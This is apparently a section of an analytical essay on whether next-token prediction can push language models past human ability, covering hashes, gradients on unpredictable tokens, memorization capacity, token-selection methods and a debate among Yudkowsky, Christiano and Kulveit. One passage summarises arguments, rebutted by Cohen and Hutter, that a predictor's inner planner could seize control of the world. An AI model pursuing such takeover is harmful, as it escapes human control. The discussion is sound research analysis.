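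| Assumed share of tokens in hashes | Share of loss, prose at 2.07 bits per character | Share of loss, prose at 0.84 bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 11.1% |

With the higher figure for prose, hashes' share of the loss is about the same as their share of the tokens, because each prose token covers twice as many characters as a hash token. With the lower figure, their share of the loss more than doubles. Hashes therefore make up a growing share of the loss as a model gets better at prose, even though the data and the model's predictions of the hashes don't change.

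### How much a better predictor could improve on

Most of that loss is probably unavoidable. The table sorts the kinds of text in this section by the barrier that usually matters most.

| Text | Main barrier | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Commit identifier or file hash without its input | Informational | Memorizing repeated strings |
| Random key | Informational | Copying or memorizing repeated keys |
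| Ciphertext without its key | Inversion, if the cipher is strong | None for a practical predictor |
| Base64 of readable text | Learning | Large |
| Base64 of a compressed image | Mostly informational | Small |
| Plaintext, then its hash | Evaluation or learning | Large in principle |
| Hash, then its plaintext | Inversion | Only if the plaintext is easy to guess |
| Generated mathematics question, then its answer | Evaluation or learning | Large |
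| Code in a notebook, then its output | Evaluation or learning, or informational if data is missing | Depends on the notebook |
| Compiled code, then its source | Inversion, but often feasible | Moderate |

Missing data seriously limits how well a model can predict the outputs in notebooks. Lozhkov and colleagues found that a quarter of the notebooks in a collection from Kaggle, a data science website, loaded a table from a separate file. If a notebook prints the average of a column in such a file, a model can't compute that average from the code. For compiled code, a model can often work out what the original program did, but the compiler may have discarded the comments and the names the programmer chose.

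Hashes that follow their input are probably a very small part of the total, because hashes mostly serve to identify things without reproducing them. If hashes make up 1% of tokens, as in one row of the table, and one hash in a hundred comes after its complete input, a predictor that learned to compute all of these would lower the total loss by only 0.01% to 0.02%. The one-in-a-hundred figure is an assumption, and the true share could be higher or lower.

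Computed answers are much more common than hashes. DeepMind Mathematics alone is over 1% of the Pile, and notebooks and compiled code together are over 2% of StarCoder2's data. Not all of those tokens are answers or outputs, and some of the outputs are easy or impossible to predict. But if ordinary training data does push models beyond what the people who wrote it could do unaided, arithmetic and program outputs probably account for most of that effect, and hashes for very little.

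These figures come from open projects, and Elazar and colleagues note that the developers of systems such as GPT-4 have disclosed little about their training data. The amounts also depend on developers' choices. The Pile's developers chose to include DeepMind Mathematics, and StarCoder2's developers compiled about four million programs to make their pairs. Developers can easily generate more such text, so it can make up a larger share of a model's training data than it does of the web.

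## What training does with tokens a model cannot predict

Training data contains many digits that a model can't predict, such as those of a commit identifier in a bug report. The training program treats them like any other token and adjusts the model's parameters to make the digits that appear in the text more likely.

### The gradient for one digit

Suppose the digit is a 7, and each hexadecimal digit is a separate token. An untrained model that gives equal probability to all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has a loss of about 15.6 bits on this token. Once the model has learned that only the sixteen hexadecimal digits can come next, its loss falls to 4 bits and stays there.

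The last layer of the model produces a score z<sub>j</sub> for each token j, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If token y comes next, the loss in natural logarithms (which change only the unit) is

$$-\ln p_y = \ln \sum_k e^{z_k} - z_y$$

Differentiating with respect to the score z<sub>j</sub> gives

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_y)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - [j = y]$$

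where the last term is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. The gradient is therefore the predicted probability minus the outcome, and training moves each score a little in the opposite direction.

At the uniform prediction, the gradient is 1/16 − 1 = −15/16 for the 7 and 1/16 for each of the other fifteen digits. Training raises the score for 7 and slightly lowers the rest. But the next hash may have a "c" in that place. Averaged over the sixteen equally likely outcomes, the gradient for any one digit is

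$$\frac{1}{16}\left(-\frac{15}{16}\right) + \frac{15}{16}\cdot\frac{1}{16} = 0$$

If the scores drift away from uniform, the average gradient pushes them back. For example, if the model gives 7 a probability of 0.10 and every other digit 0.06, its average loss rises to 4.01 bits. The average gradient for 7 is then 0.10 − 0.0625 = 0.0375, so training lowers its score.

Although the average is zero, the gradient on the scores for a single random digit has a length of about 0.97, compared with only 0.010 to 0.014 for a word that the model already predicts with 99% probability. *ReMiT* (2026), a paper on weighting tokens differently in training, cites an argument by Yang and colleagues that improbable tokens have too much influence on a model's updates because their gradients are larger. Averaging over a batch removes most of the effect. With 1,000 random digits, the remaining gradient typically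 has a length of about 0.03 and points in a random direction.

### Recognizing the format

A model can reach 4 bits by learning the format of hashes, without remembering any particular hash.

In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), models trained repeatedly on one random string of up to 1,024 tokens from a small alphabet. Their accuracy rose quickly to the level of random guessing and then stalled. The paper calls this stage the "Guessing-Phase", when the models had learned which tokens the string used but not yet their order.

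*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) shows the same kind of learning on strings new to the model. The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B on many random sequences. The entropy floor was 704 bits per sequence. Training lowered the loss on new random sequences from 1,068 bits to about 840, but didn't bring the loss on any training sequence below 704. The adapter had therefore learned the general form of the random sequences without measurably memorizing any of them.

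### Memorizing strings that repeat

The pushes from different hashes cancel only in parameters that affect the predictions for all of them. Some parameters may matter only after the digits "e3b0c4", which begin the hash of the empty string. The next digit in that hash is always a 4, so every copy pushes the score for 4 up. Few other hashes interfere, because only about one in 17 million starts with the same six digits.

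In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store in this way. They trained small GPT-style models from scratch on sequences of 64 random tokens from a list of 2,048, so each sequence had 704 bits of entropy. No model can predict a new such sequence, so any loss below 704 bits on a training sequence must come from memorization. If the loss falls to 100 bits, for example, the model has stored 604 bits of that sequence.

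The total information stored rose with the amount of data, up to a limit of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 10 billion parameters could store about 225 million commit identifiers if it stored nothing else. Training would also have to repeat each one many times. In one of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a model with 8 million parameters was trained for about 256 passes over 8 million sequences, but it stored only a little over half as much as it did with smaller datasets. The researchers expected the amount to keep rising with more training.

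Other experiments give different capacities. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. In *Memorization for Good* (2023), a pretrained GPT-2 memorized random orderings of bytes in under 1,000 passes when training could adjust only 1,000 parameters. More adjustable parameters made memorization faster. With 10,000, the model needed 1,673 passes to memorize 3,000-token messages, and with 100,000 it needed 184.

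Memorized strings take up space that a model could use for something else. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts they could recall. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. They then added seven tokens of junk for every useful token, using biographies of so many other people that the same person rarely appeared twice.

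With 100 exposures to each useful fact, models trained with the junk stored 20 times less useful knowledge than models trained without it. Even after 1,000 exposures, they stored less than models trained without junk had stored after 100, by a factor of 1.3. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned on their own that text with this token was worth storing.

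The junk biographies looked just like the useful text, but a model can usually recognize a hash by its format. That format may work like the marker, so hashes probably waste much less capacity than the junk biographies did.

### Random noise in the training data

Ru, Xie and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the case of hashes in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025). They added sequences of random tokens to OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, so that noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They then trained models with GPT-2's design and 124 million parameters on it. Most tokens in GPT-2's list were equally likely to appear in the noise, but about 100 were made more common to resemble the garbled text on real websites.

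The models' loss on the noise fell very slowly. Their loss on clean text was about 0.2% higher with 5% noise and about 1% higher with 20%. Some of this increase occurred because the noise replaced clean text in a fixed amount of training. The difference was smaller between models that had trained on equal amounts of clean text.

One explanation for the small effect of noise assumes that clean text and noise never share the same opening. The total loss is then a weighted sum of two losses, one for each kind of text, and a model that can tell them apart can make good predictions for both. The same is roughly true of a hash in a bug report once its first few digits show that it is a hash.

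Ru and colleagues also tested whether the noise made the models less useful. They kept each model fixed and trained a simple classifier on its internal numbers. The table gives the classifiers' average accuracy on four text-classification tasks. "Gaussian noise" means random tokens concentrated in a narrow part of the token list.

| Noise in training data | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
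|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1% random | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5% random | 71.1% | 70.9% |
| 20% random | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.8% | 71.1% |

The researchers warn in their abstract that random noise may harm performance on such tasks, and they report a drop of 1.5%. But that drop comes from the Gaussian noise and appears only with the linear classifier. The ordinary random noise made almost no difference, even at 20%. On text from Wikipedia and arXiv, the models trained with noise had a slightly lower loss than the one trained without it, which the researchers didn't expect.

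These results come from small models and easy tasks, so they don't rule out subtler harm in large models. However, hashes and keys almost certainly make up far less than 20% of ordinary training data, so they probably do little damage to a model's other abilities.

### Sorting tokens by how their loss changes

Developers can also leave unpredictable tokens out of the loss. The model still uses these tokens as context for later ones, but errors in predicting them add nothing to the gradient.

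In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) first tracked the loss on individual tokens during training. They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text, and measured its loss on the same 320,000 test tokens after every billion training tokens.

| Course of the loss | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Stayed low | 51% |
| Fell | 26% |
| Rose | 12% |
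| Stayed high | 11% |

Only about a quarter of the tokens accounted for the improvement. Lin and colleagues think the loss on the last group stayed high mainly because of randomness in the text. The loss on some tokens kept fluctuating. Many of these tokens came from gibberish, timetables and lists of references, but some were common conjunctions and punctuation marks in ordinary sentences.

Selective Language Modeling uses a second model, the *reference model*, to choose which tokens to train on. The reference model is first trained on high-quality text. A token's *excess loss* is its loss under the model being trained minus its loss under the reference model. Only the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss count towards the gradient. The numbers below are invented to show how this works.

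| Token | Loss, model in training | Loss, reference model | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" in "United States of America" | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Digit of a new commit identifier | 4.0 bits | 4.0 bits | 0 bits |
| Last digit of a product that only the reference model can work out | 3.3 bits | 0.1 bits | 3.2 bits |
| Middle digit of a product that neither model can work out | 3.3 bits | 3.3 bits | 0 bits |

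The method correctly drops the commit identifier. It also drops the middle digit, even though the numbers before it fully determine it. Using high loss to find files without patterns, as the OpenCoder developers did, has the same weakness.

TinyLlama's average score on a set of mathematics and science tests rose from 21.6% with ordinary continued training to 38.1% with token selection. Much of the gain may come from concentrating on the subject of the tests, because the reference model had trained on half a billion tokens of mathematics and most of the tokens it selected were closely related to mathematics. The result therefore doesn't show that unpredictable tokens had greatly harmed training.

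A second experiment separates the two effects better. Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the same web text as the main model and dropped tokens on which the reference model had a high loss or was very uncertain. The average score rose from 21.5% to 24.8%, but it fell to about 20% when they used either measure alone and kept only half the tokens. Dropping the least predictable tokens seems to help a little, as long as the selection isn't too strict. They tested models of at most 7 billion parameters and suggest that very large models may learn to concentrate on useful text without any selection.

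The idea of excess loss comes from RHO-LOSS, a method that Mindermann and colleagues introduced in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning* (2022). RHO-LOSS selects whole examples, and its second model trains on a random sample of data kept apart from the training set. Selecting by high loss alone would favour a mislabelled picture, but RHO-LOSS skips it because both models have a high loss on it. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) applied RHO-LOSS to language models, with a small second model to save computation.

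Selection itself takes compute. *No Train No Gain* (2023) lists training the second model, running a pass over the whole training set to record its losses, and running extra forward passes to choose each batch. Lin and colleagues cite it for the finding that choosing batches this way isn't computationally efficient. Selecting tokens instead of examples doesn't save much compute either. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that the model still has to process the full text, which limits the saving to the last layer.

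Later methods try to make the reference model more useful or need less compute. *ReMiT* uses a version of the model that has already been through reinforcement learning to weight tokens in an earlier stage of training. *ssToken* (2025) selects tokens for fine-tuning and calls for methods that are more practical and flexible than training a separate reference model.

### What a flat loss can hide

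A token whose loss has stayed high for most of training may still be learnable. In Barak and colleagues' experiments on learning the parity of a few hidden bits, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

Suppose each label gives the parity of bits 3 and 8 of a random string, and the model gives "even" and "odd" a probability of 1/2 each. Averaged over all strings, the gradient on the model's scores is zero. It is also zero among the strings in which bit 3 is a 1, because bit 8 is equally likely to make the label even or odd. But among the strings in which both bits are 1, the label is always "even", and the average gradient for "even" is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2. A network that has started to combine those two bits therefore gets a consistent gradient. For a truly random digit, the average gradient is zero in every such group.

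A network can also learn late, as in *grokking*, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022 on small algorithmic datasets such as tables of modular addition. The network first memorizes its training examples while its loss on new ones stays high, and that loss drops much later. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* describes this as a competition between the time it takes to memorize and to generalize.

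Token selection could prevent a model from learning what it would otherwise learn late in training. If the reference model also still predicts parities at chance, the parity tokens have zero excess loss, so the method drops them even though the model needs to train on them.

Anyone with the program that produced the text can test for an informational barrier directly. They keep everything on the page before the token fixed, choose everything hidden again at random, and rerun the program. A commit identifier changes when the hidden files change, so no amount of training would help a model predict a new one, but a parity label stays the same, so its loss is avoidable in principle. The test can be impractical, for example when a hash is printed before its plaintext, because choosing a new plaintext that fits the hash means inverting the hash function. People then have to reason about how many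 plaintexts are possible.

Even when the earlier text determines a token, training may not find the rule. Shuffling the inputs, as in the control for claims about full hashes, is a sensitive test of whether it has. An ordinary loss curve wouldn't show an improvement of only 0.001 bits per digit, but the difference in loss between true and shuffled pairs, averaged over a few hundred thousand digits, probably would. A clear difference proves that the model has begun to learn the rule, but a model that shows none may still learn it later.

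Researchers can then train on smaller versions of the task to roughly estimate how much training the full version needs. If parities of two, three and four hidden bits each take many times longer to learn than the last, they can estimate the time for five before giving up on it. They can also check whether the loss falls when the examples include worked steps, as it did for parities and multiplication.

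## Whether training pressure toward such text matters

Yudkowsky's critics mostly accept that the training objective does not limit models to human ability. They dispute whether we can infer much from this about the models that training actually produces, all of which are very far from a perfect loss.

### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Christiano had objected that the difficulty of GPT's task means little for a model so far from the limit. Under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the commenter antimonyanthony asked why the distance from the limit should matter.

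Christiano answered with the example of a rock-paper-scissors game in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random wins a third of the time. If a trained policy (a rule for choosing moves) wins 33% of its games, we learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play.

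The example fails with the simplest version of RSA. The encryption key is public, so a player could encrypt "rock", "paper" and "scissors" and check which result matches the message. Practical versions avoid this by adding random padding before encrypting, so the same word gives a different ciphertext each time. Nobody knows an efficient way to guess the word from that ciphertext noticeably better than chance.

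Suppose a player has to predict which of three moves an opponent has chosen, given only the ciphertext of that move. The ciphertext determines the move, so the entropy floor is zero. A child who guesses evenly among the three moves has a log loss of 1.58 bits, and so does the best cryptographer in the world. A predictor's distance from the floor therefore doesn't measure how capable it is.

Christiano's argument doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about the objective, and he didn't mean it to. He agreed that gradient descent on GPT's loss "could produce wildly superhuman systems". He argued that a model can be far from perfect at an enormously hard task and still be unremarkable.

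### The slope at human level

A defender of Yudkowsky's essay, replying to a similar objection from Kulveit, agreed that one can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular system will reach. But on the defender's reading, Yudkowsky's argument is about whether a model that already has human abilities could still lower its loss by predicting better than humans, in which case training would keep pushing it to do so. How far the model is from the lowest possible loss would then be irrelevant.

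Training pressure works only where partial progress lowers the loss. In encrypted rock-paper-scissors, a player who has learned half of a decryption method still wins a third of the time, so no small adjustment is better than another. Partial progress on a full-strength hash doesn't lower the loss either.

Base64 is different because a model can learn to decode it in small stages. Early on, the model already does better than most people, who can't read base64 at sight. Multiplication is in between, since models often get stuck on the middle digits.

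Training can push a model past human level on some text and give it no usable signal on other text. Large primes and hashes show most clearly that there is no ceiling, but they also give gradient descent the least signal to learn from, which weakens the argument.

Another commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* thought the pressure on GPTs was special because people apply it deliberately. Nobody tries to make an individual human brain as good as possible at predicting its senses, whereas developers modify a GPT whenever it predicts badly and keep testing it on harder tasks. This is a reason to expect fast progress where progress is possible, but deliberate pressure doesn't create a gradient for training to follow where there is none.

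### Where a limited predictor spends its capacity

Kulveit's main reply is about what he calls *cognitive economy*. Humans and GPTs both have a fixed amount of computation, and the problem is how to divide it up so that the total error is as small as possible. A sensible predictor would use little of it on a string introduced as "a list of random numbers", especially if inverting the process behind the numbers would take a lot of computation.

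He compares this to people trying to predict lottery numbers. They would gain a great deal by succeeding, but we can infer little about what people are like from that. He argues that we similarly can't use a list of primes on the internet to infer what a future GPT will learn.

The log loss gives hard tokens no special importance. Ward A, another commenter, gave the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Someone testing a model would ask for the country, but a bit saved on "rainy" or "capital" lowers the loss exactly as much as a bit saved on "Kenya", and there are many more words like "rainy" than tests of knowledge.

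A circuit for computing SHA-256 would have to compete with memorized text for a model's parameters. As a rough calculation, suppose the circuit took up 100 million parameters, a figure invented for this example. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, those parameters could instead store 360 million bits of memorized text. If each memorized string appeared once more in the training data, memorization would reduce the model's total prediction loss by 360 million bits. The circuit would reduce it by 256 bits per hash, so to match that it would need about 1.4 million new hashes, each printed after its complete input. If each memorized string appeared 100 more times, it would need about 140 million.

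By those numbers, the circuit could be worth its capacity in a large enough dataset. But gradient descent doesn't weigh the loss a skill would eventually save against the capacity it would use. It makes whatever small change lowers the loss now, so a model may never develop a skill that is worth its capacity unless a series of such changes leads to it.

Two commenters on the essay disagreed about whether training would encourage a computation that improves prediction only slightly. When a hash comes before its plaintext, a model could in principle generate likely plaintexts, hash them internally, and assign those hashes higher probability. One commenter said that training would select against this, because the chance of picking the right plaintext is far below the chance of guessing a single character of the hash. The other replied that raising the probability of the right hash from 10<sup>−20</sup>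 to 10<sup>−10</sup> is still an improvement.

Both have a point. Suppose a model can name a plaintext that has a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> of being the right one. It should give that plaintext's hash a probability of 10<sup>−10</sup> and spread the rest evenly. When the guess is right, its loss on the hash is about 33 bits instead of 256. The average saving is

$$10^{-10} \times (256 - 33) \approx 2 \times 10^{-8} \text{ bits per hash}$$

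That improvement is real, but smaller than the gain from lowering the model's loss on the word "the" by a millionth of a bit. If the model put most of its probability on its guess, its loss would be far higher than if it had ignored the plaintext.

The same trade-off can make a model superhuman where that is easy to achieve. Kulveit called GPT-4 "width superhuman" because its task is roughly to model the writing of all humanity. A single human mind is poorly suited to that task, just as one person would do worse than Amazon's software at recommending products to a hundred million customers, though they might well beat it for one customer they had studied closely. Kulveit likewise guessed that humanity as a whole would predict text significantly better than GPT-4 if everyone were assigned one other person to study. On this account, most of the model's capacity goes into covering many subjects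 and writers, and very little into hashes.

titotal, who had doubted that a model trained on human chess could beat Stockfish, made a related point about efficiency. He couldn't rule out that a future GPT would beat the best human players. But in 2023 GPT still made illegal moves, while Stockfish was already far beyond any human, and he thought the loss function was partly to blame. Whatever a model spends on predicting human players' habits, it can't spend on finding better moves.

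### In order to predict people, or by predicting them

Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would write or *by* predicting it, that is, whether the thinking is a cause or an effect of the prediction. Ability that comes from copying human steps is an effect of predicting human words. Text that lists primes after their product would have to build ability that comes before prediction, because it shows no human steps to copy and a model must be able to factor the product before it can predict the primes.

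A system trained to predict doesn't have to think in predictions. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the model to a person doing a maths problem. Prediction shaped the person's brain, but they recite the order of operations and carry the one without feeling that they are predicting anything. Christiano also thought that "figure out who to simulate, then simulate them" was probably a bad description of what GPT does, even if much of its ability comes from copying human thought. Kulveit expected that some of GPT-4's algorithms developed because they help predict text, and others because human writing already contains them.

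Later experiments give mixed evidence. In a test close to the one Christiano proposed, Meta's Code World Model predicted program outputs best when it reasoned in ordinary language, although that reasoning was also the longest. But models can also decode base64 and multiply without writing any steps for a person to recognize.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would cause human extinction. They attribute two of these to Yudkowsky. One is that a predictor needs a part that decides what to think about, and that this part seizes control of the world in order to predict better. The other is that a model that can simulate human planning must contain a planner, which then pursues goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter's view of imitation is relevant here, but neither of these arguments concerns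 a ceiling on ability, so rebutting them does not rebut the argument from hashes and primes.

Part of their reply to the second argument bears on Christiano's question. They distinguish human planning, which is "a bit lazy" but pretty good, from optimal planning with unlimited resources. A predictor of human behaviour needs human planning. Anyone who claims that optimal planning would help predict events on Earth has to explain how. This supports the view that predicting people mostly teaches a model human methods, at least for planning.

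Cohen and Hutter's argument is less convincing for text in general, because software wrote so much of it. They assume that the training data records human actions, and a good imitator of humans would be bad at long multiplication. But a language model that predicts invoices has a lower loss if it multiplies as accurately as a calculator. Training on such text therefore favors calculating better than people do, but predicting hashes or totals doesn't reward planning in the outside world.

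Cohen and Hutter also use economic reasoning like Kulveit's against another of the six arguments, in which a hidden planner inside the network merely approves the output of a part that imitates humans. They argue that training would reuse the planner's parameters for something that lowers the loss, such as spotting exceptions. The same reasoning suggests that a partly formed circuit for SHA-256 wouldn't last long, since it would take up parameters without improving predictions.

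### Letting a model reason before it predicts

In ordinary pretraining, a model predicts each token in one forward pass. Reinforcement Pre-Training, a method introduced in 2025, lets a model write out some reasoning before it predicts the next token of an existing text, so it can work out results that need more computation than one pass provides.

The page doesn't contain the reasoning, so the training program can't teach it by ordinary next-token prediction, but it can use reinforcement learning. The model writes several chains of reasoning and ends each one with a prediction. The program compares the predictions with the token on the page and makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. A person doesn't have to mark the predictions, because the text contains the answer.

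Written reasoning makes it easier for a model to predict results that it has to compute. A model could in principle work out the SHA-256 hash of a short plaintext this way, which would reduce its loss on the hash by up to 256 bits. The intermediate states alone would take about 2,000 tokens, at two hexadecimal digits per token. Reasoning helps much less with recovering an input from its hash. To find a password by hashing each of 100,000 candidates, the model would have to write over 200 million tokens. No amount of reasoning helps it predict a commit identifier when the committed files aren't in the text.

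Reasoning before predicting a token takes so much computation that developers have to choose which tokens to use it on. If a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before every token of a dataset, it needs about 1,000 times as many forward passes. If it reasons once before only one token in 1,000, the number of forward passes roughly doubles. Eight attempts at each of those tokens would add eight times the original number.

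An obvious way to choose tokens is to run a small model over the text and keep those for which its predictions are most uncertain. The table uses invented numbers to show which ones this rule would select. The last column assumes that the model reasons without mistakes.

| Next token | Loss without reasoning | Selected as hard? | Loss after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "of" in "United States of America" | 0 bits | No | 0 bits |
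| Middle digit of a product | 3.3 bits | Yes | 0.1 bits |
| Digit of a hash after its plaintext | 4.0 bits | Yes | 0.1 bits |
| Digit of a new commit identifier | 4.0 bits | Yes | 4.0 bits |
| A writer's choice among eight equally good words | 3.0 bits | Yes | 3.0 bits |

Hard tokens chosen this way include unlearnable ones. Removing files full of hashes would help, but the problem in the last row occurs even in clean text. A mathematician can start a proof with "Let", "Suppose", "Take" or "Consider", and a model can't work out which by reasoning about the mathematics. In ordinary prose, choices like this are probably much more common than digits that a model could calculate.

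These tokens also reward luck. Suppose a model makes eight independent guesses at a random hexadecimal digit. The chance that at least one is right is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^8 \approx 40\%$$

In those cases, the program strengthens whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. The effects cancel on average over many digits, as they do in ordinary training on random strings, but they add noise and waste computation.

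One remedy is to reward the number of bits that the reasoning saves. The program can compare the model's probability for the true token with and without the reasoning:

$$\text{reward} = \log_2 P(\text{token} \mid \text{text, reasoning}) - \log_2 P(\text{token} \mid \text{text})$$

If the model already gives a random digit a probability of 1/16, the average reward can't be above zero, and reasoning that leads the model to a confident guess makes the average negative. For the middle digit of a product, the reward for good reasoning would be about 3.2 bits.

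This reward also favours probabilities that match how often each outcome occurs, which a reward for correct guesses doesn't. If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, always guessing heads is right 90% of the time, while randomly guessing heads nine times in ten is right only 82% of the time, so rewarding correct guesses favours always guessing heads. If the model's probabilities followed its guesses, it would give tails zero probability, and its log loss on the first tail would be infinite.

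Neither reward solves the problem of skills that a model learns late. A model that can't yet multiply gets the middle digit of a product right about one time in ten, about as often as it would guess a random decimal digit. If developers drop every token on which reasoning doesn't help at first, they will drop some that would have become learnable later. Selecting tokens by excess loss can cause the same problem.

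Reasoning before prediction could also blur Christiano's distinction. The model starts with steps it learned from human writing, but the reward depends on whether the prediction matches the page, and a calculator or a program may have produced that part of the page. If a strange method of multiplying works better than the one in school textbooks, training will favour it, and the model could end up using steps that no human uses.

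### Pretraining or reinforcement learning

Some results from 2026 go beyond what human experts had managed, such as Claude Mythos Preview's attack on the HAWK signature scheme. A finished model's success can't show whether such abilities came from predicting text or from reinforcement learning afterwards, because developers normally use both.

Reinforcement learning could account for such results without the no-ceiling argument. It can reward a correct answer whether or not a person could have found it. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, became far better than any human at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to predict. A program can check a proof, a factorization or an attack on a cipher, so reinforcement learning can reward those too.

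Reinforcement learning usually needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, this training mainly taught models to write out steps they had already learned. Those models were small and the task was simple. A model that spends a billion tokens on a cipher may have learned much more during reinforcement learning than they did.

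In Chen and colleagues' tests of program outputs, GPT-5.6 Sol, a current model, did about twice as well on the shorter runs with high reasoning as with minimal reasoning. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach long reasoning, so reinforcement learning probably matters a great deal for running code. But the comparison varied how much the model wrote, not how developers trained it, so the knowledge that makes the reasoning work may still come from pretraining.

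A better test would be to give the model the same problems before and after reinforcement learning, with many attempts for the earlier version. If the earlier version solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the later version solves it half the time, reinforcement learning has mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If the earlier version never succeeds, the result is harder to interpret, because its chance of success may be too small to show up in that many attempts. Testing research problems this way would also be expensive, since the cryptographic results cost about $100,000 each and 1,000 attempts at that price would cost $100 million. No such comparison appears to be public for the models behind these results.

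Even that test wouldn't isolate the effect of hard-to-predict text. To do that, developers would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with computed results and hashes in its data and one with ordinary text in their place, and compare them on unrelated tasks. Two smaller, similar experiments suggest that what a model learns from harder predictions only partly transfers to other tasks. Training on execution traces didn't help Meta's models fix bugs in real software, and learning to predict the moves from the final position helped Finzi and colleagues' chess model judge positions but not solve puzzles.
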